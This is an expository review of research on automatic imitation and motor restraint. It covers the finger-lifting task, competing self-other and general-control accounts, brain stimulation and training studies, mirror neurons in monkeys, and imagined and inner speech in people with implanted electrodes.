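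The errors come closest to real copying. On incongruent trials, the students in the 2017 experiment made nearly four more errors per hundred trials than when the hand was still, and at least some of those must have been lifts of the finger they saw. But they had been told to lift one of those two fingers within moments, as fast as possible, so the seen movement only had to influence a choice they were already making. A better test of whether it can start a movement by itself is to lift the finger on the screen and show no cue. Czekóová and colleagues included ten such trials in every block of 90, but analysed only the others. The published effects therefore show a measurable influence on people who are about to move, but no evidence that a person who is merely watching is close to lifting her finger.

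## Does resisting imitation need special brain machinery or only general self-control?

On an incongruent trial of the finger task, people nearly always lift the correct finger even though the hand they see lifts a different one. If the self-other account is right, resisting imitation should depend on brain regions that aren't needed to resolve other kinds of conflict. If the general-control account is right, resisting imitation should engage the same regions as any other conflict.

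### Two regions that also help people understand minds

From 2001, Marcel Brass and his colleagues compared incongruent with congruent trials using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Their studies linked resisting imitation to the right TPJ and the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies on the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. Both regions also become more active when people work out what someone else believes or wants. In 2005 the group compared resisting imitation with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while the word spells a different colour. Activity in the prefrontal cortex was higher when people overcame the habit of reading, while activity in areas linked to telling self from other, including the right TPJ, was higher when they resisted imitation. By 2009 Brass and his colleagues had proposed that the TPJ separates a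 person's own plan from the other person's, and that the medial prefrontal cortex ensures the person carries out their own.

A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so studying people with damage to the region is a better test of whether the task depends on it. In 2010 Stephanie Spengler, Yves von Cramon and Brass studied patients with damage to the frontal lobes or around the TPJ. Among the TPJ patients, those who had more trouble resisting imitation also had more trouble taking another person's perspective, as Sowden and Shah's theory predicts. Among the frontal patients, trouble resisting imitation went with trouble reasoning about other people's mental states. Bigger lesions tend to impair more abilities, which could produce correlations like these without any shared process, but lesion size wouldn't easily explain why imitation was linked to perspective-taking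 only in the TPJ group and to reasoning about minds only in the frontal group.

Researchers can also briefly change how a brain region works in healthy people, for example by running a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the cells under one of them slightly more likely to fire. In 2012, Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* that such a current over the right TPJ helped people both to resist imitation and to take someone else's visual perspective. In 2015, Sophie Sowden and Caroline Catmur used repeated magnetic pulses to dampen the same region. People then resisted imitation less well than after pulses to a control site, but the location of the moving finger affected them no more than before. If the TPJ handled every kind of conflict, both effects should have changed.

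Hogeveen, Obhi and colleagues (2014) used a closer comparison in *Task-dependent and distinct roles of the temporoparietal junction and inferior frontal cortex*. They gave 48 people either 20 minutes of electrical current over the right TPJ, 20 minutes over the right inferior frontal cortex (on the lower side of the frontal lobe), or a 30-second sham. Everyone then did the finger task and a matched version in which the hand stayed still and one of its fingers was highlighted. Compared with the sham, stimulating either region reduced interference from the moving finger by a little over half a standard deviation but did not affect interference from the highlight.

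This is the best evidence that resisting imitation differs from resisting other distractions, but it is weaker than it looks. Hogeveen and colleagues compared stimulation with the sham separately in each finger task. One result reached significance and the other did not, but that doesn't establish that the two differ, and they report no direct comparison. Their overall analysis did find that the effect of stimulation depended on the task, but it included a third task, a conversation, which is quite different from the other two. With 16 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about one standard deviation or more. When small studies do detect weaker effects, their estimates tend to be too large.

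In the conversation, a partner kept touching her face. People who had received current over the inferior frontal cortex copied her more than those in the sham group, while current over the TPJ made no clear difference. Hogeveen and colleagues concluded that the inferior frontal cortex increases or decreases copying to suit the situation. They thought the TPJ separates one's own actions from another person's, and that this matters less when people copy a gesture several seconds later.

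Duffy, Luber and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing activation in the right temporoparietal junction using theta-burst stimulation*, tried a similar conversation after a stronger treatment, short bursts of magnetic pulses that excite the right TPJ. After real stimulation, their 47 participants touched their hair and face 1.2 times as much in the conversation as when alone, and after a sham, 4.2 times as much. Duffy and colleagues concluded that the TPJ favours a person's own actions over other people's even when copying would help the conversation along. Real pulses can hurt and sham ones don't, so discomfort could have changed how people behaved. The baseline period alone also lasted only 30 seconds, and the researchers had to exclude eight people who hadn't touched their hair or face during it.

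These results don't show clearly what the TPJ does. If it always favours the self, stimulating it should make people worse at taking someone else's perspective, but Santiesteban's participants got better. Participants also improved in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Temporoparietal Junction and Inferior Frontal Cortex* (Nobusako, Nishi and colleagues, 2017), although that experiment had only 10 people in each group and no non-social conflict task. If the TPJ instead switches between self and other as needed, as Sowden and Shah proposed, it is odd that stimulating it reduced copying in a friendly conversation.

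People with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched, raise a similar problem. *Self–other control processes in social cognition* (de Guzman, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports that they have trouble resisting imitation but no trouble taking another person's perspective. If a single switch controlled both abilities and worked badly, they should have trouble with both.

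### The same regions as for any hard task

The imaging evidence was weak from the beginning. Brass's 2001 study had 10 participants and used a fixed-effects analysis, whose results can't be generalized beyond the people scanned. Later studies that found activity in the TPJ or medial prefrontal cortex were also small.

*Functional Specificity and Sex Differences in the Neural Circuits* (Darda, Butler and Ramsey, 2018) reports two larger experiments, with 28 and 50 people. The exact position of brain regions varies from person to person, so the researchers used separate tasks to find each participant's multiple-demand network and the regions used for reasoning about minds. They then measured activity in both during the finger task. Resisting imitation engaged the multiple-demand network, but the medial prefrontal cortex and the right TPJ showed no trend towards greater activity. The right TPJ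 did respond to conflicts about location.

Darda and Ramsey (2019), in *The inhibition of automatic imitation*, combined 12 imaging studies with a total of 300 participants. For each point in the brain, they calculated how often studies had found activity within 10 millimetres, giving more weight to larger studies, and compared the result with 5,000 simulations that scattered the activity at random. They found consistent activity in frontal and parietal parts of the multiple-demand network, but not in the medial prefrontal cortex.

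Darda and Ramsey did find activity in the right TPJ when they used the ordinary difference between incongruent and congruent trials, which mixes imitation with location. Only a few studies had separated the two. In the three that measured imitation on its own, no peak of activity fell in the part of the TPJ that people use to reason about minds, but some did in the four that measured the effect of location. Other research has linked the right TPJ to shifting attention and to revising expectations after a surprise. Seeing someone lift a different finger from the one you are supposed to lift might engage it for either reason, without your having to distinguish their plan from your own.

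This favours general control, but the meta-analysis is not fully independent of the 2018 experiments, which supplied about a quarter of its participants and part of its evidence on imitation alone. The multiple-demand network also covers much more of the brain than the regions for understanding minds, so activity is more likely to fall inside it by chance. Darda and Ramsey answer that their map of the smaller network still covered a good deal of cortex. Part of the overlap may also come from seeing the movement rather than from resisting it. Imitation on its own engaged the inferior parietal cortex on both sides, which belongs to the multiple-demand network, but researchers also count parts of the parietal cortex in the human mirror system.

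Comparing incongruent with congruent trials can also miss activity that is the same in both. If the TPJ labels every movement of the observed hand as somebody else's, it should do so whether or not that movement matches the person's own. Subtracting one kind of trial from the other would then cancel its activity, even though damage to the TPJ might still make people copy. So the imaging results weaken Brass's proposal that these regions resolve the conflict, but the TPJ could still help people resist imitation in a way that doesn't depend on conflict.

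### How competition alone can slow a finger

The general-control account also needs to explain how an all-purpose process could produce the results of the finger task. Ward and Ramsey (2024), in *Integrating social cognition into domain-general control*, offer a working computer model based on interactive activation and competition, an established approach in psychology. In such models, simple units represent what a person perceives and the responses she can make. Units that go together excite each other, and units for rival responses inhibit each other. Being told to follow the number strengthens the links from numbers to fingers, but seeing a finger move still has some influence on the response.

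The invented figures below illustrate a much simpler version of this idea. At each step, the number adds 10 units of activation to the finger it cues, and the moving hand adds 1 unit to the finger that matches its movement. The person moves when one finger's activation is 990 units ahead of the other's.

| Trial | Added to the correct finger | Added to the other finger | Lead gained per step | Steps until she moves |
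|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 11 | 0 | 11 | 90 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Incongruent | 10 | 1 | 9 | 110 |

The matching hand shortens the response by 9 steps and the conflicting hand lengthens it by 11, roughly the same balance as in real response times. If the activation also varied randomly from moment to moment, the wrong finger would sometimes respond, most often on incongruent trials, where people do make the most errors. The calculation doesn't depend on whose finger was observed moving. Better control would mean giving more weight to the number or less to the hand.

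In many models of this kind, activation also fades, so a weak input only raises it to well below the level that triggers movement, however long the input lasts, while a strong input raises it past that level. That might be why someone who only watches a hand move keeps still.

If a model reproduces the effect without a self-other process, response times can be explained without one, but the brain may still have one. Richard Cooper, Catmur and Cecilia Heyes had earlier reproduced the effects of both imitation and location with a single process that took different inputs. Bennett Bertenthal and Matthias Scheutz criticised their model.

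Ward and Ramsey's conclusion is also less absolute than the general-control account. They suggest assuming, unless there is evidence otherwise, that control is general but that the information it works on can be specifically social. Darda and Ramsey draw a similar distinction, in which the brain may use special regions to recognise a moving hand as another person's and a common process to choose between that person's movement and one's own. In support, they cite findings that the right TPJ responds more when a partner looks human and is believed to be human, and that the medial prefrontal cortex influences imitation when the other person looks straight at the participant.

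If that is how the brain works, the conflicting results could both be right. Dampening the TPJ could blur the information about whose movement it is, making people worse at resisting imitation without changing how they handle location conflicts. The multiple-demand network would still settle both kinds of conflict. General control also seems to matter for understanding other people's viewpoints, since *Stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impacts conflict resolution* reports that stimulating a general-control region affects perspective-taking.

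Supporters of the self-other and general-control accounts could agree that the brain represents whose action it is. Their remaining dispute, narrower than the usual one, would be about whether the brain needs a separate process to act on that information.

### Does practice at resisting imitation carry over?

If resisting imitation and taking another's perspective rely on the same process, practice at one should improve the other. In *Training social cognition*, Santiesteban, White and colleagues (2012) gave 53 adults about 40 minutes of practice at one of three tasks. One group lifted the same finger as a hand on a screen, and another always lifted the opposite finger. A third group did a non-social task of similar difficulty. They wore a red sticker on one finger and a green sticker on another, and when they saw a red or green circle, they had to lift the finger with the other color.

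The next day, everyone did the Director task. The participant sees a set of shelves from the front, while a character called the director stands behind the shelves and can't see into some of the compartments. When the director asks the participant to move the small apple, the smallest apple may be in a compartment that only the participant can see. The participant should then move the next smallest, which they can both see. People got 56% of these trials right, compared with about 90% when the two views didn't conflict.

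The group that had practised lifting the opposite finger did better than the other two groups. Eye tracking showed that they also looked about half as often at the object the director couldn't see, averaging 11 looks, compared with 20 for the people who had practised imitating and 24 for those who had practised with colours.

The same experiment also supports the general-control account, because practice with colours improved people's ability to resist imitation about as much as practice at lifting the opposite finger did. The self-other account gives no obvious reason to expect this. But only the opposite-finger practice improved perspective-taking, which is hard for the general-control account to explain.

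Participants did not take these tests before the training, which weakens both conclusions. The groups might have differed from the start, or the people who practised imitating might have become worse at resisting it. Santiesteban and colleagues also found no benefit in a test that asked why characters in stories behaved as they did, but most people did so well that there was little room to improve.

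The effect on the Director task has appeared again in children. *Training self-other distinction facilitates perspective taking in young children* describes an experiment in which three groups of 25 children aged three to six trained for 10 minutes. Those who did the opposite of what they saw chose the correct object more often than those who imitated or did a non-social task. The overall difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). *The "director" task*, a summary from the research group at the University of Copenhagen, reports no improvement after the non-social training. An earlier conference paper, *Imitation inhibition training enhances perspective taking in preschoolers*, gives the preregistered sample, the number of children the researchers had publicly committed to test, as 50. The final experiment had 75, so the preregistration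 may not have covered the whole comparison.

Other studies have looked for benefits beyond perspective-taking. De Guzman and colleagues trained 25 people either to copy finger movements or to do the opposite. The next day, they measured how these people's hand muscles responded to a magnetic pulse as they watched a needle go into someone's hand. This response usually weakens when people feel pain or see someone else in pain, so the researchers treated a weaker response as a sign of empathy. It was weaker for the needle than for a harmless touch in the group that had done the opposite, but slightly stronger in the group that had imitated. In a second experiment, with 44 people, self-reported empathy rose only in the group that had done the opposite. Neither experiment included practice at a non-social conflict, so they can't show that the social kind was necessary.

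Oliveros, Santiesteban and Ulloa (2025) did include that comparison in *Training self-other distinction*, testing 104 people before and after training. Self-reported empathic concern fell after both kinds of practice. People who had practised resisting imitation reported better control of their emotions, but neither kind of practice changed how well participants reasoned about other minds or their self-reported perspective-taking. This contradicts the idea of a broad improvement in social understanding, though a questionnaire about perspective-taking is a poor substitute for the Director task.

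Bukowski, Todorova and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-cognitive training impacts emotional and perceptual self-salience but not self-other distinction*, suspected that practice at resisting imitation instead changes how much priority people give to information about themselves. They tested 90 women in one experiment and 109 in another. Participants judged their own or a partner's feelings and matched shapes to labels such as "you" and "your best friend". The practice did not consistently help people keep their own feelings apart from the partner's, and in the second experiment the group that had resisted imitation did slightly worse than the group that had imitated. The training did seem to make people give themselves more priority, although the researchers had expected any such effect to be the opposite.

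This increase in self-priority is hard to reconcile with Santiesteban's result, since giving oneself more priority should make it harder to see the shelves as the director does. But Bukowski and colleagues didn't use the Director task, so they didn't test that result directly. They also didn't preregister their analyses, and the increase was significant in only some comparisons.

Some kinds of copying may also require people to tell self from other. In *Monkey Do, Monkey See?* (Ducret, Chabanat and colleagues, 2025), 76 adults copied an actor's gestures for about four minutes. Half copied as if in a mirror, raising their right hand when the actor raised the left. The other half used the same hand as the actor, which is harder when two people face each other. Afterwards, the same-hand group was 88.5 ms faster at judging whether an object was on another person's left or right, though the margin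 of error only just excluded zero.

The advantage from this training is weak evidence for a shared process. Using the same hand as someone who faces you is practice at working out their left and right, so the training was close to the test. The training was also harder than mirroring, and there was no equally difficult non-social practice to compare it with. Ducret and colleagues found no sign that the advantage depended on the viewing angle. One angle placed the participant directly behind the person in the picture, where the two shared the same left and right, so an improvement in perspective-taking should have helped least there.

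Training people to resist imitation may improve their performance on the Director task, but this isn't established. The effect has appeared in adults and in young children, both times in small groups and against a non-social comparison. Claims that the training improves social understanding more widely have mostly not held up.

### Experiments that could decide

A better stimulation study would give the same people both of Hogeveen's finger tasks, the one with the moving finger and the one with the highlighted finger, and directly test whether stimulation changes one more than the other. It would show both left and right hands on the screen to separate imitation from location. It would also stimulate a control site that produces the same sensations, so that discomfort couldn't explain the result. It would need about 48 people in each group, three times as many as Hogeveen and colleagues had,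 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they reported, and more if the true effect is smaller.

The most useful training experiment would repeat Santiesteban's three groups with tests before and after practice. It would also add a version of the Director task in which an arbitrary rule, rather than another person's view, determines which compartments count. If practice at resisting imitation improves performance only on the version with a person, that would support a process that deals with self and other. If it improves performance on both, the training has probably taught people something more general about ignoring what they can see. The researchers would need to preregister both studies, including the comparison between social and non-social conflict, because small studies can easily produce a significant result in one task and not the other by chance.

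## How does the motor system represent a movement without making it?

Electrodes in the brain give more direct evidence than response times or brain scans about what happens inside someone who sees a movement and keeps still, because they record the firing of individual cells. In monkeys, some of the cells that respond to a watched action send fibres to the spinal cord, which contains the nerve cells that make the hand and arm muscles contract. Yet the monkey's muscles stay inactive while it watches.

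### Mirror neurons that reach the spinal cord

Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, tested 64 corticospinal neurons in two macaques, in the premotor region where neuroscientists first found mirror neurons. Each monkey watched an experimenter pick up a piece of food between finger and thumb, just out of the monkey's reach. While it watched, 14 of the cells fired more than they did at rest, and 17 stopped firing completely. Most of those 17 fired more than at rest when the monkey picked up food itself. Earlier researchers had reported almost no cells that fell silent like this, perhaps because a typical mirror neuron fires so little at rest that a drop is hard to see.

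The premotor region supplies only about 4% of the fibres that run from the frontal lobe to the spinal cord. About half come from the primary motor cortex, which has the most direct control over the fingers. Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues recorded 132 spinal-projecting cells there, also in two monkeys (*M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, 2013). Of these, 65 were mirror-like. All 65 fired more than at rest when the monkey grasped something, but when it watched the experimenter, 38 fired more and 27 fired less. One of the 27 fired 30 to 35 times a second at rest, slowed down when the experimenter reached, and sped up to 90 when the monkey did. Electrodes on up to 11 arm and hand muscles picked up no activity while the monkeys watched.

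The 38 cells that increased their firing while the monkey watched were, on average, only about half as active then as when it grasped. The difference was much larger in one monkey, where these cells reached 17% of their maximum during watching and 64% during grasping, than in the other, where they reached 44% and 60%.

A few cells in the motor cortex connect directly to the nerve cells that drive the fingers. Vigneswaran and colleagues identified five of them among the mirror-like cells, and three of the five fired more during watching. Other parts of the nervous system can block many connections in the spinal cord before they pass on a signal, but they can't block these direct ones. So the three cells must have pushed the finger muscles slightly towards contracting, and something else must have kept the total push too small to move the fingers.

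### How the muscles could stay still

The simplest possibility is a switch that blocks movement. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, describe one for saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make when people look from one thing to another. A group of brainstem cells called omnipause neurons blocks every saccade for as long as it keeps firing. Meanwhile, activity in the cortex can build up without moving the eyes. When this activity is strong enough to silence the omnipause neurons, the eyes jump.

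A block could also act further down, in the spinal cord, much as signals from the brainstem paralyse the body during dreaming sleep. Vigneswaran and colleagues cite a finding that a monkey's spinal cord uses less energy while the monkey watches an action. This could mean either that other cells are inhibiting the spinal cord or that the brain is sending it less excitation.

The other possibilities need no switch. To see how they work, suppose two brain cells drive one muscle. Let x1 and x2 be the changes in the cells' firing rates from rest, negative for a fall. The muscle contracts if its drive, x1 + x2, reaches 4.

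| What the monkey does | x1 | x2 | Drive to the muscle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps | 3 | 3 | 6 | Movement |
| Watches, and the cells cancel out | 3 | −3 | 0 | No movement |
| Watches, and the cells respond weakly | 1 | 1 | 2 | No movement, because 2 is below 4 |

In the second row, both cells are as far from their resting rate as they are during a real grasp, so a researcher would record strong activity, but its effects on the muscle cancel. The third row has the same pattern as grasping and differs only in strength. Recordings from the motor cortex show some of each, because some cells' firing rates rise while others' fall, and the rises are smaller than during a grasp. A pattern of (3, −1) would combine the two mechanisms and also give a drive of 2.

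The two mechanisms differ in how easily a small extra input would cause a movement. If something else added 2.5 to the drive, the weak copy would reach 4.5 and the muscle would contract, while the cancelling pattern would reach only 2.5. A brain that relied on the threshold alone would therefore always be close to copying what it saw, unlike one that relied on cancellation.

Cancellation between two cells is the simplest case of output-null activity, an idea that Matthew Kaufman and colleagues put forward in 2014. Real muscles depend on a great many cells, each with a different influence, so many patterns of firing produce no net drive. The brain could use those patterns for planning or simulating, and the others for moving. Cancellation doesn't require any cell to fall below its resting rate. If the second cell in the example excited an inhibitory cell in the spinal cord, the drive would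 be x1 − x2, and (3, 3) would give 0. So counting how many cells rise and how many fall can't show whether a pattern would move the muscle.

Kaufman's team studied how monkeys prepare their own movements. A monkey saw a target, waited for a signal, and then reached for the target. The researchers used data from the reaching period to calculate how much each pattern of brain activity contributed to muscle activity. When they applied these weights to the waiting period, the predicted muscle activity was close to zero, although the brain cells were active.

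Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, doubts that this mechanism kept the arm still. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues used a very similar calculation and found that activity during the wait already pointed in the direction of the coming reach. Unlike Georgopoulos's monkeys, Kaufman's had to keep looking at the centre of the screen while they waited. Gaze affects these cells, so the change of pattern might have had more to do with the eyes than with holding back the arm. Lebedev also notes that weights estimated from correlations need not match real connections between cells and muscles.

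Output-null patterns also don't explain every case of keeping still. Darlington and Lisberger recorded from a region of the frontal lobe that helps monkeys follow a moving object smoothly with their eyes. As the monkeys waited for a target to move, cells there became more active in a pattern that predicted eye movement, but the eyes stayed still. The researchers think this region controls how strongly the eyes respond to motion, and that its output has little effect until something moves. When they briefly moved the target during the wait, the monkeys' eyes followed it faster the later in the wait it moved. If simulated actions worked like this, the brain could represent them in the same pattern as real ones, but wouldn't carry them out without some further input.

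### Is watching like holding back?

If the brain actively suppresses watched movements, activity during watching should resemble activity when an animal deliberately holds back a movement. Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, compared the two in 302 cells from two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw an object that either it or the experimenter might grasp. A green light on the monkey's side meant that it should grasp the object, a green light on the other side meant that the experimenter would, and a red light meant that nobody should move.

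In the primary motor cortex, activity during watching was much more like activity during holding back than activity during grasping. Jerjian and colleagues measured the overlap between activity patterns on a scale from 0 to 1. Among mirror cells that project to the spinal cord, the pattern for watching a finger-and-thumb grip overlapped by 0.32 with the pattern for holding back, but by only 0.05 with the pattern for making the grip. For a whole-hand grip, the overlaps were 0.39 and 0.19. In the premotor cortex, by contrast, the patterns for grasping and watching were fairly similar.

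This is the best evidence from single cells for active suppression, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the monkeys were suppressing the movement they saw. Jerjian and colleagues measured this overlap between 100 and 400 milliseconds after the light came on, and the experimenters typically took slightly more than 400 milliseconds to begin moving, so the monkeys had no movement to copy yet. Because they had to grasp the object on most trials, they probably prepared to grasp it every time. When the light signalled them not to, they had to drop that plan, whether or not the experimenter was about to move.

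Kraskov and colleagues had also thought the silenced cells in their study probably help the monkey withhold many kinds of hand movement, since adult macaques rarely imitate. The cells fell silent even when the experimenter only mimed the grip, or when the monkey couldn't see the experimenter's fingers close on the food. This fits the general-control account better than the self-other account.

It also complicates Hurley's suggestion that the brain works out whose action it is representing by monitoring whether it has inhibited the output. The silenced cells fire more when the monkey grasps and less when someone else does, so they look like good candidates for this signal. But if they also go quiet when the monkey holds back, their silence indicates only that the monkey isn't moving. The brain would need some other signal to tell the experimenter's grasp from one the monkey has decided not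 to make.

In *Human primary motor cortex is both activated and stabilized during observation* (2014), Hari, Bourguignon and colleagues asked 14 healthy adults to keep up a light, steady pinch while watching someone else pinch every few seconds. They recorded the magnetic fields of the participants' brains from outside the skull, along with the electrical activity of a hand muscle. In nine participants, they could measure how closely the rhythms in the two recordings matched. During each observed pinch, the rhythms of the motor cortex weakened, as they do when people move. But the match between brain and muscle at 16 to 20 cycles per second grew stronger, whereas it weakens or disappears when people move themselves. The researchers concluded that watching activates the motor cortex while inhibition stabilises its output.

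But the participants had been told to keep their grip steady, and a tone sounded whenever their force strayed. Seeing another hand pinch may simply have reminded them to be careful. People with no reason to keep their grip steady might not show the effect.

Hannah, Rocchi and Rothwell (2018), in *Observing Without Acting*, looked in humans for the mixture of cells whose activity rises and cells whose activity falls. They applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of 20 volunteers and measured the resulting twitches in two hand muscles. Pulses that send current forwards through the brain may excite different cells from pulses that send it backwards, so the researchers expected one kind to produce bigger twitches while people watched a grip and the other to produce smaller ones. On average, watching did not change the twitches from either kind of pulse. Some people's twitches grew a lot and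 others' shrank a lot, and each person's twitches tended to change in the same direction with both kinds of pulse.

The twitches grew when people went from looking at a blank screen to doing the task, even before a hand appeared, probably because they became more alert. Studies that compare watching a hand with resting could therefore mistake alertness for a readiness to copy. This weakens the kind of muscle evidence that Gallese and Goldman relied on. But alertness doesn't explain why the muscle that would make the movement often responds most.

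### Different patterns for doing and watching

The separation account predicts that the brain uses different patterns of activity for doing an action and watching it. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that this was partly true in the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys that made and watched reaching movements. Some patterns appeared in both cases and followed a similar course, while others appeared only when the monkey reached or only when it watched. Most of the similarity was in the population as a whole, and individual cells often behaved differently between the two.

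Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, found less overlap between doing and watching for hand movements, which are more complex. Three monkeys reached for, grasped and manipulated four objects, including a sphere and a button, and then watched a person do the same. The researchers recorded 37 to 100 mirror neurons per session and looked for the patterns that distinguished the four movements. In two monkeys, the patterns for doing and watching had almost nothing in common at any point in the trial. In the third, they partly overlapped.

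Even so, some relationships between the activity patterns for different movements were the same whether the monkey was acting or watching. After the researchers mathematically aligned the two sets of patterns, the activity for the sphere was closest to that for one of the cylinders and furthest from that for the button in both cases. When the hand held the object, the match between acting and watching was 0.73, 0.54 and 0.39 along the three main dimensions, where 1 is perfect. Two samples of the monkeys' own movements from the same session matched at 0.88, 0.74 and 0.55.

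In the two-cell example, suppose a monkey's cells produce (3, 3) when it grasps a sphere and (2, 2) when it presses a button, but (3, −3) and (2, −2) when someone else performs the same actions. Another part of the brain could tell the sphere from the button equally well from either pair of patterns, but only the first pair would drive the muscle. The monkey could therefore represent someone else's action in detail in its motor system without having to suppress a movement.

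This supports separation, but it doesn't prove that the patterns for watching are output-null. Two very different patterns can both move a muscle, as (4, 0) and (0, 4) would in the example. Zhao and Schieber didn't test what the patterns did to the muscles, and they recorded from the premotor cortex, which influences the hand mostly through other regions.

They also removed the part of the activity that was the same for all four movements, such as a general rise around the time of reaching. Studies that leave it in tend to find more similarity between doing and watching, which may be partly why the premotor cells looked more alike in Jerjian's experiment. The shared part matters for restraint because a signal that simply means "move now" would be the same for every object.

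### Imagined movements

People also keep still when they imagine moving. Brian Dekleva and colleagues (2024) recorded from the motor cortex of two people with incomplete spinal cord injuries, who still had some use of their wrist, as they pushed upwards with it or imagined doing so. The researchers could divide the activity into a part shared by real and imagined pushes, a part specific to real ones, and a part specific to imagined ones. The part specific to imagined pushes changed over time in much the same way as the part specific to real ones, but in output-null patterns. So the brain seems to have run a similar process in a form that didn't reach the muscles.

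Imagining a movement may also involve less of the motor system than people have assumed. *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) combined 697 brain-imaging papers. Working-memory tasks, in which people hold information in mind, engaged 60% of the brain volume that imagined movement engages, while real movement engaged only 28%. But the working-memory network was much larger, and when the networks were matched for size, the figures were nearly equal, at 36% and 32%.

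The timing of imagined movements is better evidence that they depend on working memory. People take longer to imagine a movement, but not to make it, when they do mental arithmetic at the same time or when magnetic pulses disrupt part of their prefrontal cortex. If imagining an action takes continuous mental effort, it is more like something the person has to keep going than a movement they have to hold back.

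### Inner speech

Talking silently to oneself is probably the most common kind of simulated action. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied it in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and one had had a stroke in the brainstem. Three could still make sounds, but strangers couldn't understand them, and the fourth could move only his eyes. The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently.

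Kunz and colleagues tested two of the mechanisms described above. The patterns of inner speech should be unrelated to those of attempted speech if inner speech is output-null, and the same but weaker if a threshold keeps it silent. The results favoured the threshold. A word produced similar patterns whether a person tried to say it, imagined it, heard it or read it, and the patterns were weaker when the person wasn't trying to speak. A computer program trained only on attempted speech could also decode some inner speech.

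Attempted and imagined words also differed in something besides the size of the activity. When the researchers mixed the two at random, they found a dimension of the activity, which they called "motor-intent", that separated trying from imagining, whatever the word was. This difference was at least as large as the difference between one word and another. When the researchers removed the dimension from the data, the decoder could still identify the words but was much worse at telling whether the person had tried to say them.

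Kunz and colleagues suggest that speech might need both the word and this signal. In the two-cell example, a silent word with a pattern of (1, 1) falls short of the threshold, but if trying to speak adds (1.5, 1.5), the drive reaches 5. The signal might also open a gate further along the path to the muscles. Either way, the brain could keep words silent by leaving out the signal, so it wouldn't need to suppress each one.

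A device that turns brain activity into speech has the same problem as the brain, since it shouldn't say everything its user thinks. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words, the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as they went on. So Kunz and colleagues built restraints into their system. One version relied on separation. They trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which works only because inner speech and attempted speech produce different brain activity. Another version used a switch, which kept the system locked until the user thought of a keyword. In tests with one participant, the system correctly judged whether the user had thought of the keyword 98.75% of the time.

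### Letting in only what matters

Watching an action can't drive a movement if information about the action never reaches the cells that plan movements. In *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this information is restricted in two people paralysed in all four limbs. They recorded from the motor cortex and the superior parietal lobule, a region near the top of the brain that helps to plan movements. The participants either tried to lift, slide or rotate an object, or watched someone else's hand do it.

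About 45% of the recorded motor cortex units (single cells or small groups of them) responded when people tried to move, but only 11% responded when they watched an action. In the parietal region, the figures were 46% and 26%. Many parietal units also responded most strongly to the same action in both situations. A decoder using parietal activity during watching could identify which of three actions a person was seeing up to 85% of the time, compared with 55% using motor cortex activity and 33% by guessing.

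One participant then tried to make one movement while a video showed a hand making the same movement or a different one. There were four possible combinations of hand and action, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the decoder's best accuracy.

| What mattered to the participant | Own movement, from motor cortex | Video, from motor cortex | Video, from parietal region |
|---|---|---|---|
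| Only his own movement | 98–99% | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Only the video | Not attempted | Below 45% | 66% |
| Both, because he had to answer a question about the video | 94–98% | No better than chance | 53% |

The videos were the same throughout. When he didn't need the information in them, neither region measurably represented what he saw. When he had to remember the movement on the screen, the parietal region represented both that movement and his own, while the motor cortex still followed his own intention. Bougou and colleagues describe this as a gate that depends on relevance. They note that the parietal region belongs to the multiple-demand network, which brain scans suggest is also involved when people resist imitation.

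This seems to conflict with the finger task, in which an irrelevant hand slows people down. The difference may be timing, since the participant in this experiment knew which movement to make before the video began, while people doing the finger task are still choosing when they see the finger move. Alternatively, recordings from a few hundred units may have missed an influence so small that it slows a healthy person by only a few hundredths of a second.

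The motor cortex also responded somewhat to watching. A decoder trained on its activity while people watched could identify which hand they later tried to move with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Electrical signals that pool the activity of many cells responded clearly to observed actions too. This looks like a weak copy of the person's own movement patterns spread thinly over many cells, and a threshold might be enough to keep it from having any effect.

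### Trained monkeys and paralysed people

The evidence for active suppression comes mainly from the monkeys' primary motor cortex. The evidence for separation comes from their premotor cortex and from people imagining wrist movements. Evidence from inner speech suggests a threshold, helped by a separate signal of intention. These results don't have to conflict. The brain could keep most of its simulation in patterns that don't drive the muscles, suppress the cells closest to the spinal cord, and rely on the threshold to keep any remaining activity from causing movement.

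The monkeys are a poor guide to how much suppression an untrained animal needs, though. They had trained on the tasks for months, and the experimenters often rewarded them after trials in which they watched. In Jerjian's experiment, a monkey that lifted its hand at the wrong time lost its reward. Its motor cortex may have become less active because it had learned to sit still, and an animal that was free to move might show less suppression or none. If macaques have little urge to copy, recordings from them can show how a brain keeps the body still, but not how it resists imitation.

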